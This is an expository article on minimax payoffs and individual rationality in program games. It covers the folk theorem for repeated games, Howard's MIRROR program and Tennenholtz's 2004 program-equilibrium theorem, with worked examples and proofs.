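# Minimax payoffs and individual rationality in program games

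## The minimax payoff and the program game

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them. Each program can read the others' source code before it acts. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the field's central term, "program equilibrium", which means a set of programs, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

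Two people who act at the same moment cannot check each other's choices first, but a program can make its cooperation depend on the other program's code, which it receives as input. Mutual cooperation can therefore be stable in games where ordinary players would each be tempted to defect. This stability depends on the threat of punishing a player who defects. The minimax payoff limits how severe that punishment can be, because it is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold someone who anticipates their strategies and responds as well as possible.

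### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Every program game is built on a base game, the ordinary one-shot game that the programs play. A game in normal form consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players choose simultaneously. Each player's payoff includes everything that player cares about, so the player always prefers a higher one.

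Tennenholtz's example is a pair of programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their space than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own closed while the other's is open. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With C for cooperating (opening the space) and D for defecting, and with player 1's payoff first in each cell, it can look like this:

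| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives the usual names for the four payoffs: the temptation to defect (5 here), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the "sucker's payoff" of the lone cooperator (0). Other authors use other numbers, but the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as the payoffs keep this order.

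A player uses a pure strategy by choosing one action, or a mixed strategy by randomising, for instance by cooperating with probability one half. With mixed strategies, payoffs are averages weighted by probability, so a player who defects against an opponent who cooperates half the time gets ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most possible against given strategies of the others, and a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) prove in their textbook *Multiagent Systems* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

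In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defection is better either way, so (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium and both players get 1, although (C,C) would have given them 3 each.

Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies produces them, whether or not the players have an incentive to choose those strategies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, distinguish payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately from payoffs that are feasible "with correlation", where the players may randomise jointly. In the game Battle of the Sexes, for example, two people want to see a film together but disagree about which. Each gets 2 for going together to their own favourite, 1 for going together to the other film, and 0 for going alone. If one coin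 toss picks the film for both, each gets 1.5 on average. They can't achieve this by randomising separately, because if either person does so, the two sometimes end up at different films and their combined average falls below 3.

### How far the others can hold a player down

The minimax payoff of player i is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player i, given that player i responds as well as possible to what they do. In symbols,

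vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ]

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff function, aᵢ is an action of player i, and s₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The inner maximum is the best payoff player i can get when the others' strategies are fixed. The outer minimum is the lowest that best payoff can be across all the strategies the others could choose. The maximum only needs to cover pure actions, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure actions and so can't exceed the highest of them.

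Tennenholtz calls this number the threat point. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call it the reservation value. Its formula does not include the punishers' own payoffs, so it does not measure how much they lose by punishing.

For the running Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose player 2 is the punisher and cooperates with probability q. Player 1 then compares two expected payoffs:

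- cooperating yields 3q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q;
- defecting yields 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every q, so player 1's best payoff is 1 + 4q. Player 2 minimizes this by always defecting (q = 0), which leaves player 1 with a payoff of 1. The game is symmetric, so each player's minimax payoff is 1, while (C,C) gives each player 3.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest punishment is also what a self-interested player would do anyway. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, cites it as a game with a Nash equilibrium that gives every player their minimax payoff. This is convenient and somewhat special, since in many games a player has to accept a loss to punish another.

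The Prisoner's Dilemma also hides the importance of randomising, because its best punishment is a pure strategy. Matching Pennies shows it. Two players each display heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins a penny from player 2, and if they differ, player 2 wins a penny from player 1:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

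If player 2 tries to hold down player 1's payoff with a pure strategy, player 1 can match it, heads with heads or tails with tails, and get +1, the highest payoff in the game. The minimax payoff in pure strategies is therefore +1. If player 2 instead plays heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. One of these is positive unless q = 1/2, when both are 0. The minimax payoff with mixing is therefore 0.

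The effect also occurs outside games of pure conflict. In Battle of the Sexes, a punisher who must pick one film can hold the other person to 1 by going to the punisher's own favourite. A punisher who goes to the other person's favourite with probability one third holds that person to ⅔, since either film then yields ⅔ on average. Fudenberg and Maskin observe more generally that mixed strategies often lower the level that players can enforce. Mixing matters particularly when programs can be inspected, because a deviator who reads in the punisher's code that it will show heads can show heads too, but gains nothing from reading that it will toss a fair coin.

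### Guarantees, and von Neumann's theorem

The maximin payoff is the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. Its formula reverses the order of the two operations in the minimax formula, so the player chooses a strategy to maximise the worst payoff the others could then cause. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain the difference by imagining that one side commits to a strategy first. The player commits first for the maximin payoff, and the others respond as harmfully as they can, while for the minimax payoff the others commit first and the player responds. In both cases, whoever responds knows the strategy but not the outcome of any coin toss in it. Responding is never a disadvantage, so a player's maximin payoff is at most their minimax payoff.

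With pure strategies alone, there can be a wide gap between the payoff a player can guarantee and the payoff an opponent can hold that player to. In Matching Pennies, player 1 can guarantee only −1, since an opponent who knows the choice will mismatch it, but player 2 cannot hold player 1 below +1. Mixed strategies close the gap. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that average by doing the same.

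This is a case of the minimax theorem: in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the maximin and minimax payoffs are equal if the players can mix. John von Neumann proved it in 1928, and the problem had come from the French mathematician Borel, according to *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem*. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a short modern proof, which assumes that a Nash equilibrium exists. Let v be player 1's payoff in some equilibrium. It cannot be below the maximin payoff, or player 1 would switch to a strategy that guarantees more. Player 2 is also playing a best response, which in a zero-sum game makes player 1's payoff as low as possible against player 1's equilibrium strategy. That strategy therefore guarantees player 1 at least v, so the maximin payoff cannot be below v, and the two are equal. A similar argument shows that the minimax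 payoff is also v.

The result also holds for two-player games that are not zero-sum, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's minimax payoff and the payoff that player can guarantee both depend only on the player's own payoffs, so replacing the opponent's payoffs with the negatives of the player's makes the game zero-sum without changing either value. With three or more players, the minimax payoff can be strictly higher than what a player can guarantee.

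### Individually rational payoffs

A set of payoffs is individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax payoff, and strictly individually rational if every player gets more. Cooper and colleagues use the terms this way. Tennenholtz's "individually rational" also allows equality, but Fudenberg and Maskin use the phrase for payoffs strictly above the minimax level. A player's margin is the amount by which their payoff exceeds their minimax payoff.

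In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, (C,C) is strictly individually rational, with a margin of 2 for each player. Mutual defection is individually rational with no margin. An outcome in which one player cooperates and the other defects is not individually rational, because the cooperator gets 0 but could guarantee 1 by defecting.

The condition does not require equal payoffs. Suppose player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects half the time. Player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5, which is still strictly individually rational. If player 1 defects two thirds of the time, player 2's average drops to exactly 1, and the outcome is no longer strictly individually rational. If player 1 defects more often than that, player 2 would do better under permanent punishment.

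Some games have no strictly individually rational payoffs. In Matching Pennies, each player's minimax payoff is 0 and the payoffs always sum to 0, so one player can get more than 0 only if the other gets less.

### Programs in place of actions

In a program game, each player of a base game chooses a program from some permitted set instead of an action. With two players, program p₁ takes the text of p₂ as input and outputs a strategy p₁(p₂), while p₂ takes the text of p₁ and outputs p₂(p₁). Player i then receives the base-game payoff uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) sets up the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

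Tennenholtz traces the possibility to another of von Neumann's ideas, from the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. A player may still submit a constant program, which plays the same action whatever the opponent's code contains. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that every pure Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the program game when players submit constant programs. For example, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since nothing a player submits can change what a constant program does. Readable code adds further equilibria, such as a pair of identical programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against everything else.

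A program of that kind needs its own text for the comparison, and it cannot contain a full copy of itself, because it would then be longer than itself. Tennenholtz's programming language has a built-in expression for the text of the current program, and Cooper and colleagues likewise assume that programs can access their own code. This assumption is a convenience. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) asked whether a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene could make it unnecessary, and Oesterheld points out that quines, programs that reproduce their own source code, can give the same results for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

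*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a quine as having two parts. The first is a template of the program with a gap in it, stored as data. The second is an instruction to fill the gap with the template itself, which produces the text of the entire program. An ordinary quine prints this text, but a program in a program game can compare it with the opponent's code instead.

The programs must also halt. Suppose each begins by running the other to find out what it will do. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end, and neither outputs an action. Without actions there are no payoffs, and it makes no sense to ask whether a player gained by deviating. A deviator might even stall on purpose to avoid punishment. Authors deal with this in different ways:

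- Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, in which every program trivially halts.
- Fortnow permits any program but shrinks a player's payoff with each step of computation, and gives zero to a player whose program never halts.
- Oesterheld requires programs to halt or else assigns a default action, such as defection, to those that do not.
- Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined and compare only programs that halt against each other with probability 1.
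- Duclaux and colleagues restrict the players to a set of programs that all halt when run on one another.

In a two-player program game where programs can randomise, a punisher can hold a deviator to the minimax payoff but no lower. The punisher's program can respond to any unexpected code by playing the minimax strategy, which gives the deviator no more than the minimax payoff, whatever that code does. The deviator can guarantee at least this payoff by submitting a constant program that plays the maximin strategy. The punisher's program may read the exact probabilities from the code, but as long as it cannot predict the random draw, von Neumann's theorem ensures that no response leaves the deviator with less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this constant program always defects and never gets less than 1.

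The other players can threaten to push a deviator's payoff down to that player's minimax level, but no lower. This threat can sustain an outcome that gives every player more than their minimax payoff, because anyone who deviates alone ends up with less.

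## Threats in repeated games and early conditional strategies, 1950s to 1998

The minimax condition comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players play a base game round after round and can react to earlier rounds. By the 1950s many game theorists knew that the threat of later punishment can make almost any outcome stable in such a game. Nobody had published the result, so it became known as the folk theorem.

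### The folk theorem for repeated games

In each round the players choose actions simultaneously and then see what everyone chose. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures their patience. A payoff one round away counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away δ² times as much, and so on. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ turns it into an average, so a player who gets 3 in every round has an average payoff of 3.

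Fudenberg and Maskin give a standard version of the folk theorem. For any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and strictly individually rational, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the players discount the future little enough.

The proof uses a strategy called a grim trigger. Everyone plays their part in the intended outcome until one player deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to the minimax payoff forever. The deviator gains in one round and loses in every later one, and for a patient player the losses outweigh the gain. If several players deviate in the same round, the rest carry on as before, since a Nash equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

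No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because the player could get at least that much by responding as well as possible to the others in every round. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, regard this half of the folk theorem as obvious. They find it surprising that an outcome needs almost nothing else to be an equilibrium.

Players who cannot randomise jointly can take turns, but this only approximates the payoffs they want. Suppose the couple in Battle of the Sexes alternate between the two films and δ is 0.9. The person whose favourite comes first averages about 1.53 and the other about 1.47, whereas a coin toss would give each of them 1.5. Both averages approach 1.5 as δ approaches 1.

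### How patient the players must be

Let v be a player's payoff in each round of the intended outcome, M the most the player could get in one round by deviating, and m the player's minimax payoff. A player who never deviates averages v. One who deviates now gets M once and at most m in every round after that, which averages (1 − δ)M + δm. Permanent punishment therefore deters the deviation if

v ≥ (1 − δ)M + δm, or equivalently δ ≥ (M − v)/(M − m).

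The numerator is the one-round gain from deviating. The denominator is that gain plus the player's margin, v − m.

For mutual cooperation in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, M = 5, v = 3 and m = 1, so the players need a discount factor of at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. At exactly 1/2, a player who always cooperates gets 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and a player who defects gets 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 6. At 0.9, the cooperator gets 30 and the defector gets 14. The threshold is also 1/2 in Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the game. Below it, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round.

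The bound rises as the margin shrinks. If mutual cooperation paid 2 instead of 3, with the other payoffs unchanged, the players would need a discount factor of 3/4. If it paid 1.1, they would need 0.975. If it paid 1, the minimax payoff, the bound would be 1, and no player who discounts the future could meet it, because a deviator would keep the one-round gain and lose nothing afterwards. This is why the theorem requires strictly individually rational payoffs. An outcome with no margin, such as mutual defection, can still be an equilibrium if neither player can gain in one round by deviating.

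Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, proved folk theorems in the 1970s for players who do not discount, and their results point to the same cause. Aumann and Shapley judged a stream of payoffs by its long-run average, which a gain in one round does not change. As Fudenberg and Maskin note, the theorem then extends to outcomes that give a player exactly the minimax payoff. Rubinstein also used the overtaking criterion, under which a player prefers one stream to another if its running total eventually stays ahead. A single gain of M − v that no later loss cancels keeps the total ahead, so each player's payoff must again be strictly above the minimax payoff.

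### Making the punishers willing

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. Subgame perfection rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories in which someone has deviated. Punishing must then be at least as good for the punishers as any alternative.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat to punish a deviation with permanent defection is credible because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. James Friedman used the same idea in 1971 for any outcome that gives every player more than some Nash equilibrium of the base game. After a deviation, everyone plays that equilibrium forever. The method covers fewer outcomes than the full folk theorem, since a Nash equilibrium often leaves a deviator with more than the minimax payoff.

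Punishing at the minimax level can be expensive, as in this example from Fudenberg and Maskin:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1: D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player's minimax payoff is 0, and the punisher enforces it by playing D. The deviator answers with C and gets 0, while the punisher gets −2.

Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein used strategies that also threaten players who fail to punish. The other players minimax a deviator only long enough to cancel the gain from deviating. Anyone who fails to take part becomes the next target, anyone who fails to punish that person becomes the target after that, and so on without end. This works without discounting, because making a punishment longer always makes it harsher. With discounting, it can fail. Suppose the players in the example aim for an average payoff only slightly above 0. A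 round of punishment then lowers the punisher's payoff far more than the target's, so each threat in the chain has to be harsher than the one before it. But distant rounds hardly count, so even an endless punishment can only be so harsh, and the chain fails at some point however patient the players are.

Fudenberg and Maskin found a simpler scheme for two players that works for every strictly individually rational outcome. After any deviation, the players minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the intended outcome. If either player deviates during the punishment, the punishment starts again.

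Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the players use a public random signal to play (C,C) three quarters of the time and (D,D) otherwise, which gives each an average of 0.5. One round in which both play D as punishment is enough to deter deviations. A player who is supposed to play D, either because of the signal or as punishment, gets −1 now and expects 0.5 per round afterwards, an average of 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35. Switching to C gives 0 now, followed by a punishment phase worth 0.35, an average of only 0.315. Neither player gains by deviating from (C,C), since D against C gives −2. The punishment hurts both players, but each accepts it because refusing would delay the return to 0.5.

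With three or more players, the theorem itself can fail. In another of their examples, three players each choose one of two actions, and all of them get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. In any round, at least two players put probability 1/2 or more on the same action, so the remaining player can choose that action too and get an expected payoff of at least 1/4. Let a be the lowest average payoff in any such equilibrium. A deviator can get at least 1/4 now and at least a from the next round on, so a ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δa, which means a ≥ 1/4.

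Because the players' interests are identical, any reward for the punishers would also reward the deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such cases with a condition called full dimensionality, which requires the set of feasible payoffs to have n dimensions when there are n players. One player's payoff can then rise or fall without the others' moving in step. The other players can minimax a deviator for a while and then receive a small bonus, which a punisher who shirks loses.

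Abreu and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs. Two players' payoffs are equivalent if multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's. Only pairs matter, because an equilibrium has to deter one deviator and then one reluctant punisher at a time. For example, when three players divide a fixed sum, their payoffs always add up to the same total, so the feasible set has only two dimensions and full dimensionality fails, but no two of them have equivalent payoffs. The weaker condition is also necessary in many games, including those where every player's minimax payoff is attainable in an individually rational outcome and no two players can be minimaxed at once.

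Randomised punishments create another problem, because players in a repeated game usually see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. A punisher who is supposed to toss a coin could instead choose whichever action gives them the higher payoff. Both papers solve this by adjusting the punisher's later payoffs so that every action in the mix gives the same total payoff. Tennenholtz's 2004 theorem shows that program games need neither these adjustments nor the conditions on dimension, because a submitted program carries out its punishment even if doing so lowers the payoff of the player who chose it.

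### Metagames and the problem of matching

Threats in a repeated game depend on a later round in which to carry them out. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know which round is the last, they defect in it, since neither can be punished afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and by the same reasoning they defect in every earlier round. A game played only once seems to allow no punishment.

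In a 1971 book, Nigel Howard described what he called metagames, which replace a player's actions with rules for responding to the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 could always cooperate, always defect, match player 1's action, or do the opposite. If player 2 matches, player 1 does best to cooperate, but this is not yet an equilibrium, because player 2 would then do better by always defecting.

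At the next level, player 1 chooses a rule for responding to player 2's rule. Suppose player 1 cooperates if player 2's rule is to match, and defects otherwise. If player 2 matches, both cooperate and get 3. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because player 1 would get 1 by defecting against a matcher, and player 2 would get at most 1 with any other rule.

Howard used two tests of whether an outcome could be stable for a player. An outcome is "general metarational" if, whatever action the player switches to, the others have some reply that leaves the player no better off than before. Since the reply may depend on the switch, this means the player must get at least the maximin payoff in pure strategies. An outcome is "symmetric metarational" if the others have a single reply that leaves the player no better off whatever the player does, which requires at least the minimax payoff in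 pure strategies. Both payoffs are 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so (C,C) and (D,D) pass both tests for both players, while an outcome with a lone cooperator fails both tests for the cooperator. The tests give different results in Matching Pennies, where the pure maximin payoff is −1 and the pure minimax payoff is +1. Every outcome is general metarational for both players, but none is symmetric metarational for both.

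Howard needed the levels because a rule that responds directly to the opponent's action can be circular. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues give the standard cases in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma commit to matching each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the commitments, and nothing selects between them. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits. The same happens when two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

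Howard's hierarchy removes the circularity because each rule refers only to rules one level down. But it requires an infinite sequence of ever larger sets of rules, and Kalai and colleagues say it has not proved useful in applications. They avoid both the circularity and the infinite hierarchy with commitment devices that respond to each other instead of to the actions chosen.

### Programs that recognise each other

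A program that reads its opponent's text can be conditional in the same non-circular way. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached this idea from a 1966 argument by Anatol Rapoport. Rapoport suggested that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, so each is really choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and should cooperate. Howard replaced the players with programs to avoid the puzzles about free will and causation that this argument raises. He credited the idea of recognising an opponent's type to the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with numbers encoding their programs written on their foreheads.

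Howard rejected simulation because two programs simulating each other would never finish. His program, MIRROR, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. He imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other program once, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Each defector scores 9 and each copy of MIRROR scores 13.

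He also showed that such a program can exist by printing one in BASIC. Of its 37 lines, the first 18 are instructions, the next 18 store the same instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program compares the opponent's text with the stored lines in two passes, first checking the instructions and then the data.

Two copies of MIRROR are in equilibrium for much the same reason as two grim triggers. MIRROR defects against any other program, which holds that program to the minimax payoff of 1 when it could have had 2. In a repeated game, however, the deviator collects M before anyone reacts, while MIRROR reads the deviating program before it acts. Deviating therefore brings no one-round gain, and the equilibrium doesn't depend on the players being patient. It requires only that v ≥ m, so even a player whose v equals m gains nothing by deviating.

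Howard knew that the method was fragile, because adding a few spaces to a copy of MIRROR produces a program that recognises its own copies but defects against the original. He thought that cooperating with a wider range of opponents without being exploited was a real problem. As one remedy, he suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Allowing these differences also answered the objection that two identical programs are really one player.

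Another of his programs, TAT-FOR-TAT, does predict its opponent. It runs on a faster computer, works out what a slower program will do against it, and makes the same choice, so the slower program does best by cooperating. TAT-FOR-TAT is a working version of the matching rule in Nigel Howard's metagames, and it escapes the circularity only because one side has more computing time. If every program must eventually stop, there is always another that can run long enough to predict it, so no program is superior to all others.

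As his paper was going to press, Howard learned that Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, had reached the same result independently in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Like Howard's, McAfee's program always produced an answer, cooperated with itself and never cooperated with an opponent that defected.

Neither author went much beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma, but Ariel Rubinstein did in 1998, in a short section of a book on bounded rationality. He compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" is not an algorithm, and it does not determine what to do when both players adopt it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires knowing the opponent's intentions, which depend on one's own choice. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids both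 problems because a machine can check it by reading the opponent's description.

Rubinstein then stated a result for two-player games in general. He called an outcome enforceable if each player has an action that leaves the other no better off than in that outcome, whatever the other does. Every enforceable outcome is an equilibrium outcome when the players choose machines that read each other. In that equilibrium, each machine plays its part in the outcome if the other machine is the intended one, and otherwise plays the punishing action. He assigned a default action to any machine that never halts or gives an invalid output.

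"No better off" allows equality, so an enforceable outcome only has to give each player at least the minimax payoff. Rubinstein's punishments are single actions, so this is the minimax payoff in pure strategies, as in the symmetric metarational test. Matching Pennies therefore has no enforceable outcome.

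## Tennenholtz's theorem of 2004

Rubinstein's result covered only two-player games in which each punishment was a single action, which excluded games like Matching Pennies. Tennenholtz removed both restrictions by allowing any number of players and letting each program output a mixed strategy, from which an action is then drawn at random. He proved that the payoffs players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the base game.

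He starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma and a program of one line, which both players submit:

    IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0) ELSE DO(0,1)

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two players' programs, and DO(x,y) means "cooperate with probability x and defect with probability y". The program, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. It behaves like Howard's MIRROR, but the comparison is built into the language, so the programmer doesn't have to write it in BASIC.

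When both players submit this program in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3. If player 2 submits any other text, player 1's program defects, and player 2's payoff depends only on how often player 2's program cooperates. If it cooperates with probability q, player 2 gets 0 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − q. A program that always cooperates earns 0, one that always defects earns 1, and one that analyses player 1's code before deciding earns between 0 and 1. Even a harmless rewording such as "IF P2 = P1" earns only 1, because it is a different text. Tennenholtz also assigns a payoff below anything in the base game to a player whose text breaks the rules of the language, so nobody gains by submitting a faulty program.

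The best deviation therefore lowers player 2's payoff by two points. Duclaux and colleagues show that deviating lowers a player's payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because a deviator gets at most the larger of the sucker's payoff and the punishment payoff, and both are below the reward for mutual cooperation.

### One text for all the players

Unlike the short program, the general program must let the players take different actions even though they all submit the same text, and it must identify who deviated when there are more than two players.

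The construction begins with a table of strategies, X(i,j), with one row and one column for each player. The diagonal entry X(i,i) is the strategy player i plays in the intended outcome. Every other entry X(i,j) is the strategy player j uses to punish player i, taken from a combination of strategies that holds player i to the minimax payoff. If several combinations do this, the programmer picks one.

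After the table, the program goes through the other players in order and compares each one's program text with its own. At the first mismatch, say with player i, it plays its entry in row i and stops. If it finds no mismatch, it plays its own diagonal entry. It can do this because the built-in expression MY PROGRAM stands for its own text, and MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted it, which lets identical texts lead to different actions.

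In a three-player example, each player has one coin and either keeps it or puts it in a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all three contribute, each gets 2. A player who keeps the coin while the others contribute gets 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33, so contributing is not an equilibrium of the base game. The other two can punish a player most harshly by keeping their coins, which leaves that player with at most 1. Setting every diagonal entry in the table to "contribute" and every other entry to "keep" sustains full contribution.

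Now suppose player 2 submits a different program. Player 1's program skips player 1, finds that player 2's text differs from its own, and keeps its coin. Player 3's program finds that player 1's text matches but player 2's does not, so it also keeps its coin. Player 2 gets at most 1 instead of 2. If players 2 and 3 both deviated, player 1's program would punish only player 2, the first mismatch on its list, but an equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

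The same payoff table can sustain unequal outcomes. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the running example's payoffs, the first player gets 3.8 and the second 1.8. The second player does not cooperate less, because the first player's program would respond to any change in the text of the second player's program by always defecting.

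The proof that this works for every individually rational outcome is short. Let s* be the intended strategies, with uᵢ(s*) ≥ vᵢ for every player i, where vᵢ is player i's minimax payoff. If everyone submits the program, all the comparisons succeed and player i gets uᵢ(s*). If player i alone submits a different text, each of the others finds exactly one mismatch, with player i, and plays its part in the punishment mⁱ. Player i then gets at most

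max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, mⁱ) = vᵢ ≤ uᵢ(s*),

so the deviation brings no gain.

A deviator's program gains nothing by reading the punishment probabilities in the table, because the minimax payoff is already calculated for a player who best-responds to known strategies.

### No equilibrium below the minimax payoff

The theorem also states the converse, that no program equilibrium gives any player less than their minimax payoff. The printed proof omits this direction, and Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, credits Tennenholtz with only one direction of the folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless state the result as an "if and only if", and the converse can be proved.

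Every program outputs a mixed strategy and the players' draws are independent, so the resulting payoffs are feasible without correlation.

With two players, every equilibrium is individually rational. By von Neumann's theorem, a constant program that plays the maximin strategy guarantees a player the minimax payoff, so a player who received less in equilibrium could gain by switching to that program. The argument holds in any programming language that includes constant programs.

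With three or more players it is too weak, because the most a player can guarantee may be less than the minimax payoff. *Limits of correlation*, a paper on repeated games, gives an example, a three-person version of Matching Pennies. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 3 loses a penny if all three coins match and otherwise gets 0. If players 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin, they both show heads with probability 1/4 and both show tails with probability 1/4, so player 3 expects −1/4 from either choice. Players 1 and 2 cannot push player 3's payoff any lower if they randomise separately, so the minimax payoff is −1/4. But suppose player 3 has to commit first, by submitting a constant program that shows heads with probability w. Opponents who know w can both show heads, for an expected loss to player 3 of w, or both show tails, for an expected loss of 1 − w. One of these losses is always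 at least 1/2, so the best that player 3 can guarantee is −1/2.

An equilibrium could therefore hold player 3's payoff below −1/4 if the programming language let the other programs tailor their punishment to the deviating program.

Tennenholtz's appendix defines his language with a formal grammar. The condition in an IF statement can only test whether two items are equal or unequal. The items can be programs (P1 to Pn, or MY PROGRAM), players' numbers, actions, or variables, and variables can hold only actions. A programmer cannot quote a piece of text to compare with an opponent's program, search that program for a word, or run it. The grammar allows a program to be compared with an action, but the two are never equal, since no program consists of an action alone. A program can therefore check another player's text only by testing whether it is identical to another submitted text.

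This is enough to complete the proof. Fix an equilibrium and a player i, and consider the texts that differ from every other player's program. There is no shortage of them, because adding assignments to variables that are never used lengthens a program without changing what it does. Against any of these new texts, the other programs get the same answers to all their comparisons, so they output the same mixed strategies, s₋ᵢ. Player i can work out which action is best against s₋ᵢ and submit a new text that always plays it. This earns

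max over aᵢ of uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ,

because vᵢ is the lowest value this maximum can take. The equilibrium must give player i at least as much, or the deviation would pay. In the three-person coin game, players 1 and 2 would respond to every new text with the same two probabilities of heads, and player 3 could always choose a side that loses at most a quarter of the time.

The argument would still hold if the language also let programs quote texts and compare opponents with them. Each program could quote only finitely many texts, so the deviator could choose one that no other player's program quotes.

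A different argument is needed if the language lets programs analyse each other. In the coin game, players 1 and 2 might submit programs that recognise a constant program, read off its probability of heads, and both show the side it shows more often. A constant program would then lose at least 1/2. But player 3 could submit a program that runs the other two on its own text to find their strategies against it, then plays a best response. If the other programs halt on every input, so does this one, and it earns at least the minimax payoff. The argument is incomplete when the other programs try to predict player 3 by running player 3's program, because the simulations may never end and the outcome then depends on how the model treats programs that don't halt.

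Szentes reaches a similar conclusion for contracts that refer to one another, such as a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. He proves that, for a broad class of contracts written in a formal language, a punishment can't push the deviator below the minimax payoff. He writes that one might suspect a punishment fitted to the deviator's contract could do so, perhaps pushing the deviator as far as the maximin payoff. However, the punishment can depend on who deviated but not on what the deviator's contract contains.

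### Outcomes with no margin

The theorem requires only that each player get at least their minimax payoff, vᵢ. As with MIRROR, a deviator collects nothing before the punishment starts, so a player who would get exactly vᵢ gains nothing by deviating.

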